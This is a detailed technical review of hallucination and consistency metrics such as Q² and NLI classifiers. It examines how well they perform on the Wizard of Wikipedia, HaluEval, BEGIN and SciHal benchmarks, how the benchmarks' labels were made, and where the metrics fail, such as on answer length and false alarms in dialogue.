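The reversed order tests whether the response entails the source, which is the wrong test for consistency. A consistent response that leaves out part of its source would probably score 0.5. A response that repeats the entire Ebola sentence and adds that Merck makes the vaccine would score 1 despite the unsupported claim.

The order matters little for Q², because so few of the labelled responses needed the fallback. It matters much more when comparing Q² with whole-text NLI, which would look worse than it is if its inputs were in the wrong order.

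### The original tests

For the main test, Honovich and colleagues used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which a chatbot receives a relevant Wikipedia sentence at each turn. Three of the authors labelled responses from two systems, MemNet and dodecaDialogue, until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent responses from each, 600 in all. All three labelled the same 100 responses and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement).

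They selected inconsistent responses that were fluent and hard to spot, and skipped consistent ones that were only small talk. The set is therefore harder than ordinary output in one respect and easier in another. At a threshold of 0.5, which they chose arbitrarily, the results were:

| Method | Inconsistent responses flagged | Consistent responses passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 86.7% | 67.9% | 77.3% |
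| Q² with word overlap in place of NLI | 91.0% | 55.2% | 73.1% |
| Whole-text NLI | 83.7% | 46.8% | 65.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. Q² is clearly better than the alternatives, but about a third of consistent responses still trigger a false alarm.

The margin of Q² over whole-text NLI may partly reflect how the whole-text method was set up. That method passed under half of the consistent responses. This would happen if the experiment reversed the usual order and tested whether the response entails the source, because a correct but shorter response does not. Conversational remarks would have a similar effect in the normal order, so we can't tell from the figures which order was used. The method's NLI model was also trained only on photo captions. Still, these handicaps probably don't explain the whole advantage of Q². *TRUE* later tested both methods with 11-billion-parameter models and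 the source as the premise, and Q² remained ahead on responses from the same two systems.

Honovich and colleagues also tested whether Q² can rank whole dialogue systems. They simulated five systems in which 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the responses were inconsistent, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.98 for Q², 0.97 for Q² with word overlap in place of NLI, and 0.92 for whole-text NLI. With only five systems to rank and correlations this close to 1, the test barely distinguishes the two versions of Q².

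Q² was also tested on Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations about news articles, Wikipedia pages and facts from Reddit. Human judges had rated how well each response used the knowledge provided with it. On 260 responses, Q² had a correlation of 0.47 with these ratings, compared with 0.41 for Q² without NLI and 0.32 for USR, a metric designed for dialogue. By rank correlation, Q² was barely ahead of USR (0.46 against 0.45). The ratings are only a rough measure of consistency, because a response that ignores its source can be rated low without making any false claims.

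Dialogue NLI pairs a chatbot's statements with descriptions of its persona or with its earlier statements. For example, if the source is "i'm a manager", a chatbot that later claims to be a doctor counts as inconsistent. Honovich and colleagues switched off Q²'s filter for personal questions because the claims to be checked are personal. Q² reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for whole-text NLI with the same NLI model. The researchers had tuned the threshold for Q² on separate examples from the dataset, which may account for part of the difference.

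Smaller component models made little difference. When Honovich and colleagues repeated the ranking test with a smaller question generator, the correlation fell from 0.980 to 0.972, and with a smaller answering model it did not change. They also report that the gap between the average scores of consistent and inconsistent responses was unaffected, although their figures show a small decline. For dodecaDialogue, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with the smaller generator and to 0.42 with the smaller answering model. For MemNet, it fell from 0.62 to 0.60 in both cases. Wang and colleagues had likewise found that weaker answering models had little effect on QAGS.

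The filter for personal questions did not help separate the two groups either. In a version of Q² that wrote only one question per span, removing the filter lowered every group's average score by 0.01 to 0.03 and left the gaps between groups almost unchanged. But the labelled responses contain little pure small talk, so this was not a hard test of the filter. The filter also examines only the question, so it misses opinions that appear in the answer.

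Q² is slow because it runs three models. Checking 150 responses took one and a half to two hours on four ordinary processors, or 36 to 48 seconds per response. Anyone checking thousands of responses would need faster hardware.

### Which component finds the errors

Q² detects most errors before its NLI step. The table shows the average scores and how often the answering model found no answer in the source.

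| Responses | Questions with no answer in the source | Average score with word overlap | Average Q² score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dodecaDialogue, inconsistent | 55% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| dodecaDialogue, consistent | 15% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| MemNet, inconsistent | 62% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| MemNet, consistent | 10% | 0.66 | 0.76 |

More than half of the questions about inconsistent responses scored zero before the NLI model ran. The metric should treat invented content this way, since a source that never mentions Merck has no answer to "Who makes the vaccine?" When Honovich and colleagues replaced the source with one from an unrelated conversation, 99.6% of questions had no answer. With a source from another turn of the same conversation, 91% had no answer.

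By a rough estimate, about 85% of the gap between Q²'s average scores for consistent and inconsistent responses would remain if it checked only whether the answering model finds an answer in the source. If every question with an answer scored 1, even when the answer was wrong, dodecaDialogue's consistent responses would average about 0.85 and its inconsistent ones 0.45. That is a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.46 for the full metric. For MemNet, the gap would be 0.52, compared with 0.62. This estimate weights every question equally and leaves out the fallback, and a gap between averages is not the same as accuracy.

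The NLI model can change a question's word-overlap score in only two ways, by raising it to 1 for entailment or lowering it to 0 for contradiction. All four averages rose, so the increases outweighed the decreases, and the averages rose most for consistent responses. The accuracy results fit this, since with NLI, Q² passed about 38 more of the consistent responses but missed about 13 more of the inconsistent ones. NLI mainly helps by preventing false alarms when a correct answer is worded differently.

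A question may have no answer in the source even when the source contradicts the claim, as with the coffee response. The same can happen when a response gives the wrong year for the approval of the first Ebola vaccine. "When did the FDA approve the first Ebola vaccine?" has an answer in the source, and comparing that answer, 2019, with the response's 2021 reveals the error. But another question from the same sentence might be "Who approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021?", which has no answer because the approval came in 2019. Users therefore cannot work out from the share of unanswerable questions how many claims are unsupported and how many are contradicted.

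Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, call it an inherited error when a question repeats a mistake from the text being checked. They studied QuestEval and a later metric, QAFactEval, on summaries in which annotators had marked which words were wrong. In one set of BBC summaries with errors, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained material that the source did not support.

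A question about one part of a text can include an error from another part. This doesn't harm the verdict on the whole text, because only an inconsistent text has an error to pass on, but it can mislead a user who wants to know where the error is. For example, one summary correctly mentioned a collection of matchbox labels but added "for the past 15 years", which was not in the source. The question for the correct span was "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The source has no answer to it, so the labels look like the mistake. A simple program that checked whether each word occurs in the source located errors better than either metric.

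Honovich and colleagues consider it a major advantage that users can read the questions and answers behind a Q² score. Q² writes its questions in the same way as the metrics Kamoi and colleagues tested, though they did not test Q² itself. Its coffee example has the same flaw they found, because the question that scored zero was about "coffee", which was correct.

Shorter questions repeat fewer errors but can be too vague. For example, one summary mentions heavy rain only in Cambridgeshire, while its source article also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If the question is "Where was there heavy rain?" and the answering model picks those other counties, a correct claim looks wrong. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths, and no single length located errors better than the automatic questions.

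Kamoi and colleagues also argue that a question containing most of a sentence is a weak entailment test. To answer "Who approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021?", a model must check whether the source supports the rest of the sentence. On this view, Q² tests for entailment twice, first with the answering model and then with the NLI model. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer direct entailment methods. They base that advice mostly on how badly question-based metrics locate errors, so it is less relevant to someone who only wants to filter responses.

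### What the questions leave out

Only names and noun phrases can be answers in Q². Verbs, negation and words of degree such as "very" can affect the score only if they appear in a question and the answering model takes them into account.

Suppose a response to the Ebola source reads "The FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019". The marked spans are the FDA, the vaccine and the year, and all three are correct. The questions would be like "Who rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019?" and "When did the FDA reject the first Ebola vaccine?" A model that takes the verb into account finds no answer to any of them. One that looks for the closest match returns the FDA, the vaccine and 2019, and the response gets the maximum score of 1. Asking more questions helps little, because the same oversight affects them all. Negation carries the same risk, since "What did the FDA not approve in 2019?"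 differs by one word from a question that the source answers.

An answering model could realistically overlook words of this kind. Durmus and colleagues examined 100 question-answer pairs and found that 14% involved a mistake about whether the article contained an answer. In the tests of Q², the smaller answering model produced higher scores for every group of responses, including inconsistent ones. A weaker model would have this effect if it answered questions it should leave unanswered.

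In the summaries that Kamoi and colleagues studied, about 26% of the wrong words were outside names and noun phrases. They count these words as ignored by question-based metrics. That is too pessimistic when the metric judges a whole text, because a wrong word can still make a question unanswerable, as in the coffee example. Question-based metrics can therefore detect these words, but only indirectly.

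Relations between two marked spans are easier to check, because Q² can generate a question directly about them. *TRUE* gives an example from its paraphrase dataset, on which Q² had the highest score of any single metric. In the original sentence, Tommy Lee is the producer and Michael Beinhorn is the drummer. The paraphrase swaps them, so "Who produced the tracks?" has a different answer in each text.

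Links between clauses are harder for Q² to check because no marked span corresponds to a word like "because". According to the source in the coffee example, coffee stimulates people because of its caffeine. If a response attributed the effect to acidity instead, the questions might be "What stimulates people?" and "Whom does coffee stimulate?", and the answers to both would match the source.

Using more kinds of words as answers would close part of this gap. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) describes a claim-correction method that also uses verbs, adjectives, adverbs and words such as "not" and "never" as answers. Its question generator was trained on nine datasets, some with yes-or-no questions. With "very" as the answer, the question could be "How acidic is coffee?", and the check would compare "very" with "slightly". Detecting the error would then no longer depend on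 the answering model noticing one word in a question about something else.

Q² can also miss errors inside marked spans when it discards the questions about them. The round-trip check requires an exact match, so if the span is "the first vaccine" and the answering model returns "first vaccine", Q² discards the question. If all five candidate questions fail, Q² leaves the span out of the mean. The version in *TRUE* keeps more questions because it accepts any answer whose F1 with the span is at least 0.54. The filter for personal questions can remove questions about facts as well as opinions. The response "Your vaccine got its approval in 2021" contains a date that the source may contradict, but Q² discards "When did your vaccine get its approval?" because it contains the word "your".

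## Question answering: high scores and what produces them

Most of the gaps in Q² do not matter for an answer such as "Delhi", which has no verb, negation or link between clauses. Q² has reached some of its best scores on short factual answers like this. The main evidence comes from the HaluEval benchmark, and how much the scores mean depends partly on how its wrong answers were produced.

### How HaluEval's creators obtained wrong answers

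In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that pairs each question with text from Wikipedia and a correct answer. They then had ChatGPT write a wrong answer to each question in two stages.

In the first stage, ChatGPT received the passage, the question and the right answer, with instructions to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt listed four ways to do this: contradict the passage or invent information, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or give an answer that nobody could infer from the passage. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers per question, one from the complete prompt and one after receiving the instructions piece by piece in a conversation.

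In the second stage, ChatGPT had to pick the "best and correct answer" from two candidates. The prompt's example pairs a right answer with a wrong one, but both actual candidates were wrong, so ChatGPT tended to keep the one that looked more like a right answer.

HaluEval's labels follow from this procedure, so HotpotQA's answer counts as consistent and ChatGPT's as hallucinated. Li and colleagues hired people to label 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests, but not to label these answers.

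Some of the labels are therefore doubtful by the strict standard for consistency. An answer that is too general can still follow from the passage, as "a highway in Kentucky" would if the passage named the highway. A correct answer can also fail to follow from the passage. One question in *HaluEvalAudio 1000*, which pairs HaluEval questions with audio recordings, asks whether Arthur's Magazine or First for Women started first. The right answer is Arthur's Magazine. The passage dates that magazine to 1844–1846 but gives no date for First for Women, so it does not entail the answer.

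### Q² against other metrics

Kulkarni and colleagues compared six kinds of metric on four datasets. For two of these, they had 37 language models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, generate new responses, and they examined how the scores changed with model size, training and method of generation. The other two, BEGIN and HaluEval, already contained labelled responses, so only they could show whether a metric's verdicts were right. From HaluEval's question answering part, Kulkarni and colleagues took 10,000 answers, about half of them hallucinated. These are some of the results:

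| Method | PR-AUC | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q² with NLI | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore (similarity of answer and passage) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| LLM judge | no ranking | 0.66 |
| Critic (NLI classifier trained on dialogue) | no ranking | 0.53 |
| UniEval (ready-made consistency scorer) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The classes are balanced here, so chance PR-AUC is 0.50 and flagging every answer would give a weighted F1 of only 0.33.

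If exactly half of the answers were hallucinated, the reported figures imply that Q² caught about 84% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of the correct ones. The judge caught about 53% and wrongly flagged about 21%.

Q² has a much better F1 than Knowledge-BERTScore but a slightly lower PR-AUC. A likely reason is that a short answer often produces a single question, which usually scores 0 or 1. A metric with only two possible scores and the error rates above would have a PR-AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, consistent with the reported 0.82. Q² separates right from wrong answers well but is little help in ranking the flagged answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

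The comparison with the judge gave Q² an advantage. Kulkarni and colleagues set the threshold for Q² at the value that maximised weighted F1 on this benchmark, while the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts with no threshold to adjust. Their tables label the judge GPT-4, but according to the appendix it is gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its results are little evidence about current LLM judges.

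The judge may also have worked without the passage. Kulkarni and colleagues reused the prompts of Li and colleagues, whose standard test asks a model whether an answer to a question contains hallucinated content, without showing it the passage. Li and colleagues supplied the passage in a separate experiment, and the results improved. If Kulkarni and colleagues used the standard prompt, the judge had to rely on memory while Q² could look up the answer. In the standard test, ChatGPT was right in 62.6% of cases and Claude 2 in 69.8%, close to the judge's 0.66.

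HaluEval's second stage probably put the judge at a further disadvantage. It kept the wrong answers that ChatGPT picked as more convincing, and a related model may also be more likely to accept them. Q² works very differently, so the selection should affect it less.

### One item, step by step

Short answers suit Q² because a question and its answer together make a single claim, so a wrong claim is not averaged with correct ones. The claim usually depends on a name, a date or a number, which are the spans Q² marks. The passage is about the subject of the question and is short, at most 994 characters in *HaluEvalAudio 1000*. Question answering also contains almost no small talk, which causes many false alarms in dialogue.

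An example in HaluEval's prompt shows how this works. The question is which U.S. highway leads to Zilpo Road and is also called Midland Trail. According to the passage, drivers can reach "the nine mile byway" near Morehead, Kentucky, by U.S. Highway 60, which is the historic Midland Trail. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the hallucinated one is "U.S. Highway 70".

Q² as designed takes an output and a source, but not the question that the output answers. Its question generator therefore has only three words to work with. The generated question in this table is invented, and so are the results of the later steps:

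| Step | Right answer | Hallucinated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output | U.S. Highway 60 | U.S. Highway 70 |
| Marked span | U.S. Highway 60 | U.S. Highway 70 |
| Generated question | What is the name of the highway? | What is the name of the highway? |
| Answer from the output | U.S. Highway 60 (passes the round-trip check) | U.S. Highway 70 (passes) |
| Answer from the source | U.S. Highway 60 | U.S. Highway 60 |
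| Comparison | identical | NLI model predicts contradiction |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

Whether Q² rejects the wrong answer here depends entirely on the NLI model. If the model returned neutral, Q² would fall back on word overlap. Two of the three words match, so the score would be 0.67 and the wrong answer would pass at a threshold of 0.5. Neutral would be a defensible label, because one highway's name does not rule out a second highway.

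The vague question works because the passage names only one U.S. highway. "What is the name of the magazine?" fails because the passage contains two possible answers, and Q² cannot take into account that the original question asked which magazine came first. If the wrong answer were "First for Women", the result would depend on which magazine the answering model picked.

A tester could avoid this by joining question and answer into a sentence, such as "U.S. Highway 60 gives access to Zilpo Road". But Q² might then generate the question "What gives access to Zilpo Road?", and the passage never mentions Zilpo Road by name. A cautious answering model would return no answer, and the right answer would score 0. When Kulkarni and colleagues describe how Q² generates its questions, they mention only the model's output, so they may have used the bare answers.

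### Word overlap does as well as NLI

A high score on HaluEval does not require any inference. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani tested four simple detectors on the same benchmark. They used 1,000 examples from each part of HaluEval to set the thresholds and another 2,000 from each part to test the detectors. So, unlike Kulkarni and colleagues, they measured accuracy on answers they had not used to set the thresholds.

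Their NLI detector is a model with 184 million parameters, trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI. The premise is the first 800 characters of the passage followed by the question, the hypothesis is the answer alone, and the score is one minus the entailment probability. The other three detectors measure how similar the answer is to the passage. ROUGE-L counts shared words, BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, and the third compares the overall meaning of the two texts. Faujdar and Kadvani treated *more* similarity as a sign of hallucination, contrary to the usual practice. These are the results for question answering:

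| Detector | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.865 | 0.625 | 0.795 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.794 | 0.670 | 0.817 |
| BERTScore | 0.754 | 0.713 | 0.821 |
| Overall similarity | 0.628 | 0.730 | 0.736 |
| NLI and overall similarity combined | 0.821 | 0.766 | 0.873 |

ROUGE-L measures word overlap, not meaning, yet it ranked the answers at least as well as the NLI model did. Their 95% intervals overlap (0.797 to 0.838 for ROUGE-L, 0.774 to 0.816 for NLI), so they are best treated as tied. The NLI model had the highest precision but missed more than a third of the hallucinated answers.

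The NLI detector's false alarms were bare answers such as "Queen Margrethe II" and "two", while it accepted fluent but invented statements such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". The word "two" is not a statement, so on its own it can neither follow from a passage nor contradict it. The premise does include the question, but NLI models learn mostly from hypotheses that are full sentences. Q² reduces this problem by placing its question before both answers when it compares them. That may be part of why it was right about 87% of the time, against 77% for the NLI detector, although the two studies used different samples, NLI models and ways of setting the threshold.

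Faujdar and Kadvani justify their reading of overlap by pointing out that ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers to sound relevant, so these answers share many words with the passage. But length has a lot to do with it too. ROUGE-L is

F = 2L / (m + n)

where m and n are the numbers of words in the answer and the passage, and L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The Zilpo Road passage has 42 words. HaluEval's prompt allows the hallucinated answer about five more words than the right one, so ChatGPT could also have written the third answer in this table. The fourth is a right answer of the same length.

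| Answer | Words (m) | Shared words (L) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Highway 60 (right) | 3 | 3 | 0.13 |
| U.S. Highway 70 (wrong) | 3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| It can be accessed by U.S. Highway 70 (wrong) | 8 | 6 | 0.24 |
| It can be accessed by U.S. Highway 60 (right) | 8 | 7 | 0.28 |

When two answers are equally long, the right one overlaps more with the passage. But both long answers overlap more than both short ones, whether or not they are right. A rule that treats overlap as a sign of a wrong answer therefore picks the wrong answer from each equally long pair. It works only when the wrong answers contain more of the passage's words, because they are longer or for some other reason.

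The gain from combining NLI with similarity fits this explanation. A short right answer that the NLI model wrongly flags tends to have low similarity to a long passage, so the similarity score makes it look less suspicious. The combination weighted similarity at 0.6 and NLI at 0.4. It clearly outperformed BERTScore, the best single detector (the 95% interval for the difference in ROC AUC is 0.032 to 0.073), but some of that advantage probably comes from recognising short answers.

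### Longer answers are more often wrong

Wrong answers tend to be longer in HaluEval. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) plots the lengths and finds the same pattern in answers that two language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, gave to questions from three other datasets. Nobody had asked these models to write wrong answers, so HaluEval's prompt is not the only cause of the pattern, although it probably strengthens it. A few extra words make a large relative difference when the right answer is short. If it is "Delhi", a wrong answer with five more words is six times as long.

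Length alone detects hallucinated answers fairly well. In a test where the models first saw five example answers, flagging the longer answers gave an average ROC AUC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Using the average length of ten answers to the same question raised this to 0.72 and 0.71. Semantic entropy, a well-known method that measures how much the meaning varies between such answers, reached 0.77 and 0.73. The labels came from an LLM judge that compared each answer with a reference answer, so they measure correctness rather than consistency with a passage.

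The gap is larger in PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of answers, each with a faithful and a hallucinated answer to the same question. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Every hallucinated answer had at least 28 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A rule that flags every answer of more than 25 words would therefore be at least 75% accurate without using the filings, because it would catch all the hallucinated answers and pass at least half of the faithful ones.

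In PHANTOM, unlike in HaluEval, more overlap with the source is a sign of faithfulness. Chen, Zhu and Wang measured the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also occur in the source, and the median was 0.55 for faithful answers and 0.34 for hallucinated ones. Because this measure divides by the length of the answer, it does not reward long answers as ROUGE-L does. A detector calibrated on HaluEval to treat overlap as a sign of hallucination could therefore fail badly on other datasets.

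A classifier trained on such data can learn that long answers are usually wrong. A whole-text NLI scorer does not learn this from the benchmark, but it tends to give longer answers lower entailment probabilities because the passage has to support more. Q² can generate more questions from a longer answer, and each is another chance to find a mismatch, while a short answer copied from the passage needs only one match.

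It is not clear how much Q² gained from this. It had a much higher F1 than Knowledge-BERTScore on the same answers, so it probably does more than measure similarity or length. Faujdar and Kadvani's NLI detector also did well despite the length pattern, since it typically erred by flagging short correct answers and passing long wrong ones. Comparing correct and wrong answers of equal length would settle the question, but neither study did this.

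Even if longer answers really are wrong more often, length is a poor substitute for checking facts. *The Illusion of Progress* describes a model that, when asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, replied with a full sentence naming Jane Austen and the year 1813. The reply is correct, but a rule based on length would flag it as a likely error. If a company tells its chatbot to answer in full sentences, such a rule will flag far more correct answers than it did in testing.

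### Scientific claims

NLI models also did well in a test with no one-word answers. SciHal, a 2025 competition, used claims from Scopus AI, a research assistant that answers scientists' questions from paper abstracts. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers at the publisher Elsevier extracted 4,592 claims from answers to 488 questions. A language model inserted errors into 65% of the claims. Experts then labelled every claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable, so the labels did not depend only on the model's instructions.

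Teams competed on weighted F1 over the three labels. The winners used fine-tuned NLI models and scored 0.62. A team that combined prompted language models with a classifier of a model's internal states came second with 0.60, and another fine-tuned NLI model came third with 0.59.

These scores are lower than the 0.87 on HaluEval, but this task is much harder. It has three labels instead of two, and the test set contains only claims on which the first expert had disagreed with a language model. Two experts chose the same label for only 55% of such claims. Scoring one expert's labels against the other's gives a weighted F1 of about 0.54. The final labels, which a third expert decided where necessary, are more reliable than either expert's alone.

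Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, describe the winning entry and the alternatives they tried. These are their scores on the half of the test data that was open to the teams during the competition:

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of three fine-tuned NLI models | 0.60 |
| One NLI model, fine-tuned on disputed claims | 0.57 |
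| The same NLI model, fine-tuned on undisputed claims | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on disputed claims | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, prompted (majority of ten attempts) | 0.43 |

This result is impressive because the NLI models are a small fraction of the size of the prompted models. But the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of the experts' labels, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were given only written definitions. Schopf and colleagues found that the experts did not apply the definitions consistently. When a claim included information missing from the abstracts, the experts sometimes labelled it contradicted and sometimes unverifiable, with nearly the same justification. A fine-tuned model can learn such habits, but a prompted model loses points for following the definitions. Merging the two labels would remove this handicap.

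The test set also put prompted models at a disadvantage if they make judgments similar to those of the language model used in selecting the claims, because it contained only claims which that model had labeled differently from an expert. HaluEval's filter may have had a similar effect, so both comparisons probably make LLM judges look worse than they would on ordinary answers.

The comparison with Llama is the fairest evidence for NLI training. Llama and the single NLI model were trained on the same disputed claims, and the NLI model scored 0.57 to Llama's 0.50 despite being far smaller. Schopf and colleagues attribute the advantage to its earlier training on 885,242 NLI pairs. The organisers split the data by claim rather than by question, so every test question also appeared in the training data. This could have helped all the fine-tuned models, though fewer than 1.5% of the test claims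 closely resembled a training claim.

Earlier NLI training was not enough by itself. In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), who came third, fine-tuned the same kind of NLI model and scored 0.58 on the open half of the test data. They also took a ready-made NLI model without fine-tuning it and fed its three probabilities, along with a similarity measure, into a separate classifier trained on the SciHal labels. That scored only 0.34, about the same as guessing labels at random in proportion to their frequency.

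Fine-tuning did not remove the weakness with unsupported claims either. On 360 claims that Galimzianova and colleagues held out from training, their best model labelled 29 of the 89 unverifiable claims (33%) as entailed. It made the same mistake with 17 of the 137 contradicted claims (12%), so using it to filter answers would let through unsupported claims at almost three times the rate of contradicted ones.

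## Dialogue: false alarms and conflicting results

A conversational reply can combine a fact from the source with an opinion, a question and a reference to something said earlier. Short factual answers contain little besides the fact, and checkers that do well on them raise many more false alarms in dialogue. On HaluEval, two NLI-based methods wrongly flagged about a tenth of correct answers to questions, but about half of correct replies in conversations.

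### The HaluEval dialogues

HaluEval takes its conversations from OpenDialKG, a dataset of dialogues built around a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things such as a film and its director. The original reply counts as correct, and ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated one. Kulkarni and colleagues tested Q², an LLM judge and the Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, on 10,000 of these replies. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani tested their NLI detector on 2,000. Their published results imply the following rates:

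| Method | Questions: hallucinated flagged | Questions: correct flagged | Dialogue: hallucinated flagged | Dialogue: correct flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 84% | 10% | 84% | 54% |
| NLI detector | 63% | 9% | 78% | 50% |
| LLM judge | 53% | 21% | 90% | 42% |
| Critic | 45% | 37% | 93% | 81% |

Q² flagged 6,863 of the 10,000 replies. It caught the same share of hallucinations as in question answering but raised five times as many false alarms. Its weighted F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.63 and its PR-AUC from 0.82 to 0.54, where chance is 0.50. A checker with the same error rates but only two possible scores would have a PR-AUC of 0.59. Q²'s finer-grained scores therefore made the ranking worse, and the replies it ranked as most suspicious were hallucinated less often than the others it flagged.

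In dialogue, the NLI detector had a precision of 0.600 and a recall of 0.781. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.795 in question answering to 0.713, but it was still the best single method. Word overlap (ROUGE-L) fell much further, from 0.817 to 0.612, and BERTScore fell from 0.821 to 0.637. Combining NLI with overall similarity raised ROC AUC to 0.749, with 90% of the weight on NLI, compared with 40% in question answering. The differences in length and wording that helped simple detectors with short answers seem to be much weaker in dialogue. The NLI detector missed some errors that fitted the flow of the conversation, such as wrong film directors.

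The LLM judge also flagged twice as many correct outputs in dialogue as in question answering, so the problem isn't specific to NLI.

Some of these false alarms may be correct detections. People often say things in conversation that are not in their source, and HaluEval treats every original reply as correct. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) cites analyses of three other dialogue datasets in which more than 60% of the human replies were not fully supported by the source. If OpenDialKG is similar, a strict checker should flag more than half of the replies that HaluEval labels as correct. Nobody in these studies compared the original replies with the knowledge, so the true number of false alarms is unknown.

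### BEGIN's labels and its test of eight metrics

BEGIN avoids this problem because annotators compared every reply with its source. Dziri and colleagues collected 12,288 replies from four dialogue systems. They trained each system separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, on Topical-Chat and on CMU-DoG, a dataset of conversations about films. Three annotators labelled each reply, and the majority decided between three labels:

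- *Fully attributable* (23.5%): the source supports everything in the reply.
- *Not attributable* (70.1%): the source fails to support at least part of the reply. One such reply dates Pokémon's television debut to 1952 and names Ringo Starr as its creator. The source mentions Starr only as a narrator of *Thomas the Tank Engine*.
- *Generic* (6.4%): the reply is too vague to convey new information, such as "I don't know about that".

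The second label covers contradicted claims, unsupported claims and off-topic replies, because the boundaries between them proved hard to define in a pilot study. The instructions also assign personal stories and opinions to it, so "I saw that film twice" counts as an error in BEGIN. *TRUE* excludes such statements from factual content, and Q² is designed to ignore them. The definition used therefore determines whether a metric's handling of personal remarks counts as a mistake.

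Dziri and colleagues used these labels to test eight metrics, including word overlap, BERTScore, Q² and NLI classifiers. Attributable replies usually scored higher than unattributable ones, but the scores depended heavily on words shared with the source. On average, an unattributable reply that copied phrases from the source scored higher than an attributable reply that reworded it. Q² had this weakness too, but it was the only metric that still clearly separated attributable from unattributable replies when both were reworded. It could not distinguish generic replies from unattributable ones.

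Performance also depended on the dataset. Sources average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in Topical-Chat. For the two datasets with long sources, Q² and the similarity metrics gave nearly identical scores to attributable and unattributable replies. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the only cause.

The NLI classifiers did badly: a T5 model trained on MultiNLI had an average F1 of only 34.6% over the three BEGIN labels. This was largely because Dziri and colleagues mapped contradiction to "not attributable" and neutral to "generic". Invented details are normally neutral, so even a perfect NLI model would have put most of them in the wrong class. A consistency checker that merges neutral with contradiction does not have this problem.

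### Scores below chance

Kulkarni and colleagues left out the generic replies and tested Q² on the rest. Its PR-AUC was 0.73 on the CMU-DoG part, 0.76 on the Topical-Chat part and 0.56 on the Wizard of Wikipedia part. The first two figures are misleadingly high because most of the replies in those parts are hallucinated.

The share of hallucinated replies can be worked out from the accuracy of Knowledge-BERTScore, which measures the similarity of a reply to its source. It flagged all but one to three replies in each part. A metric that flags every reply is right only about the hallucinated ones, so its accuracy equals their share. Kulkarni and colleagues report Knowledge-BERTScore's accuracy, which they call weighted recall, as 0.83, 0.82 and 0.61. If hallucinated replies are the class to detect, these shares are also the chance levels for PR-AUC.

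| Part of BEGIN | Chance PR-AUC | PR-AUC of Q² | Weighted F1 from flagging nearly everything | Weighted F1 of Q² | Hallucinated replies Q² flagged | Faithful replies Q² flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-DoG | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 32% | 56% |
| Topical-Chat | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 50% | 76% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 61% | 77% |

The last two columns follow from the number of replies that Q² flagged and its accuracy. The CMU-DoG part has 2,950 replies, of which about 2,448 are hallucinated and 502 faithful. Q² flagged 1,066 replies, and its accuracy of 0.34 means that about 1,003 verdicts were correct. If it flagged *a* hallucinated and *b* faithful replies, then:

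a + b = 1,066

a + (502 − b) = 1,003

The solution is about 783 hallucinated and 283 faithful replies, which also reproduces the published F1 of 0.40.

On all three parts, Q² flagged a larger share of the faithful replies than of the hallucinated ones. Knowledge-BERTScore and UniEval, the ready-made consistency scorer, also had PR-AUCs below chance on every part. A metric that cannot tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones should score near chance, so the most likely explanation for all nine results is that the evaluation treated high scores as a sign of hallucination, when they should indicate faithfulness. In Dziri and colleagues' test on the Wizard of Wikipedia part, Q² gave attributable replies higher scores, which supports this explanation.

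The threshold is also puzzling, because Kulkarni and colleagues say they chose the one with the highest weighted F1, but flagging every CMU-DoG reply would have raised that score from 0.40 to 0.75.

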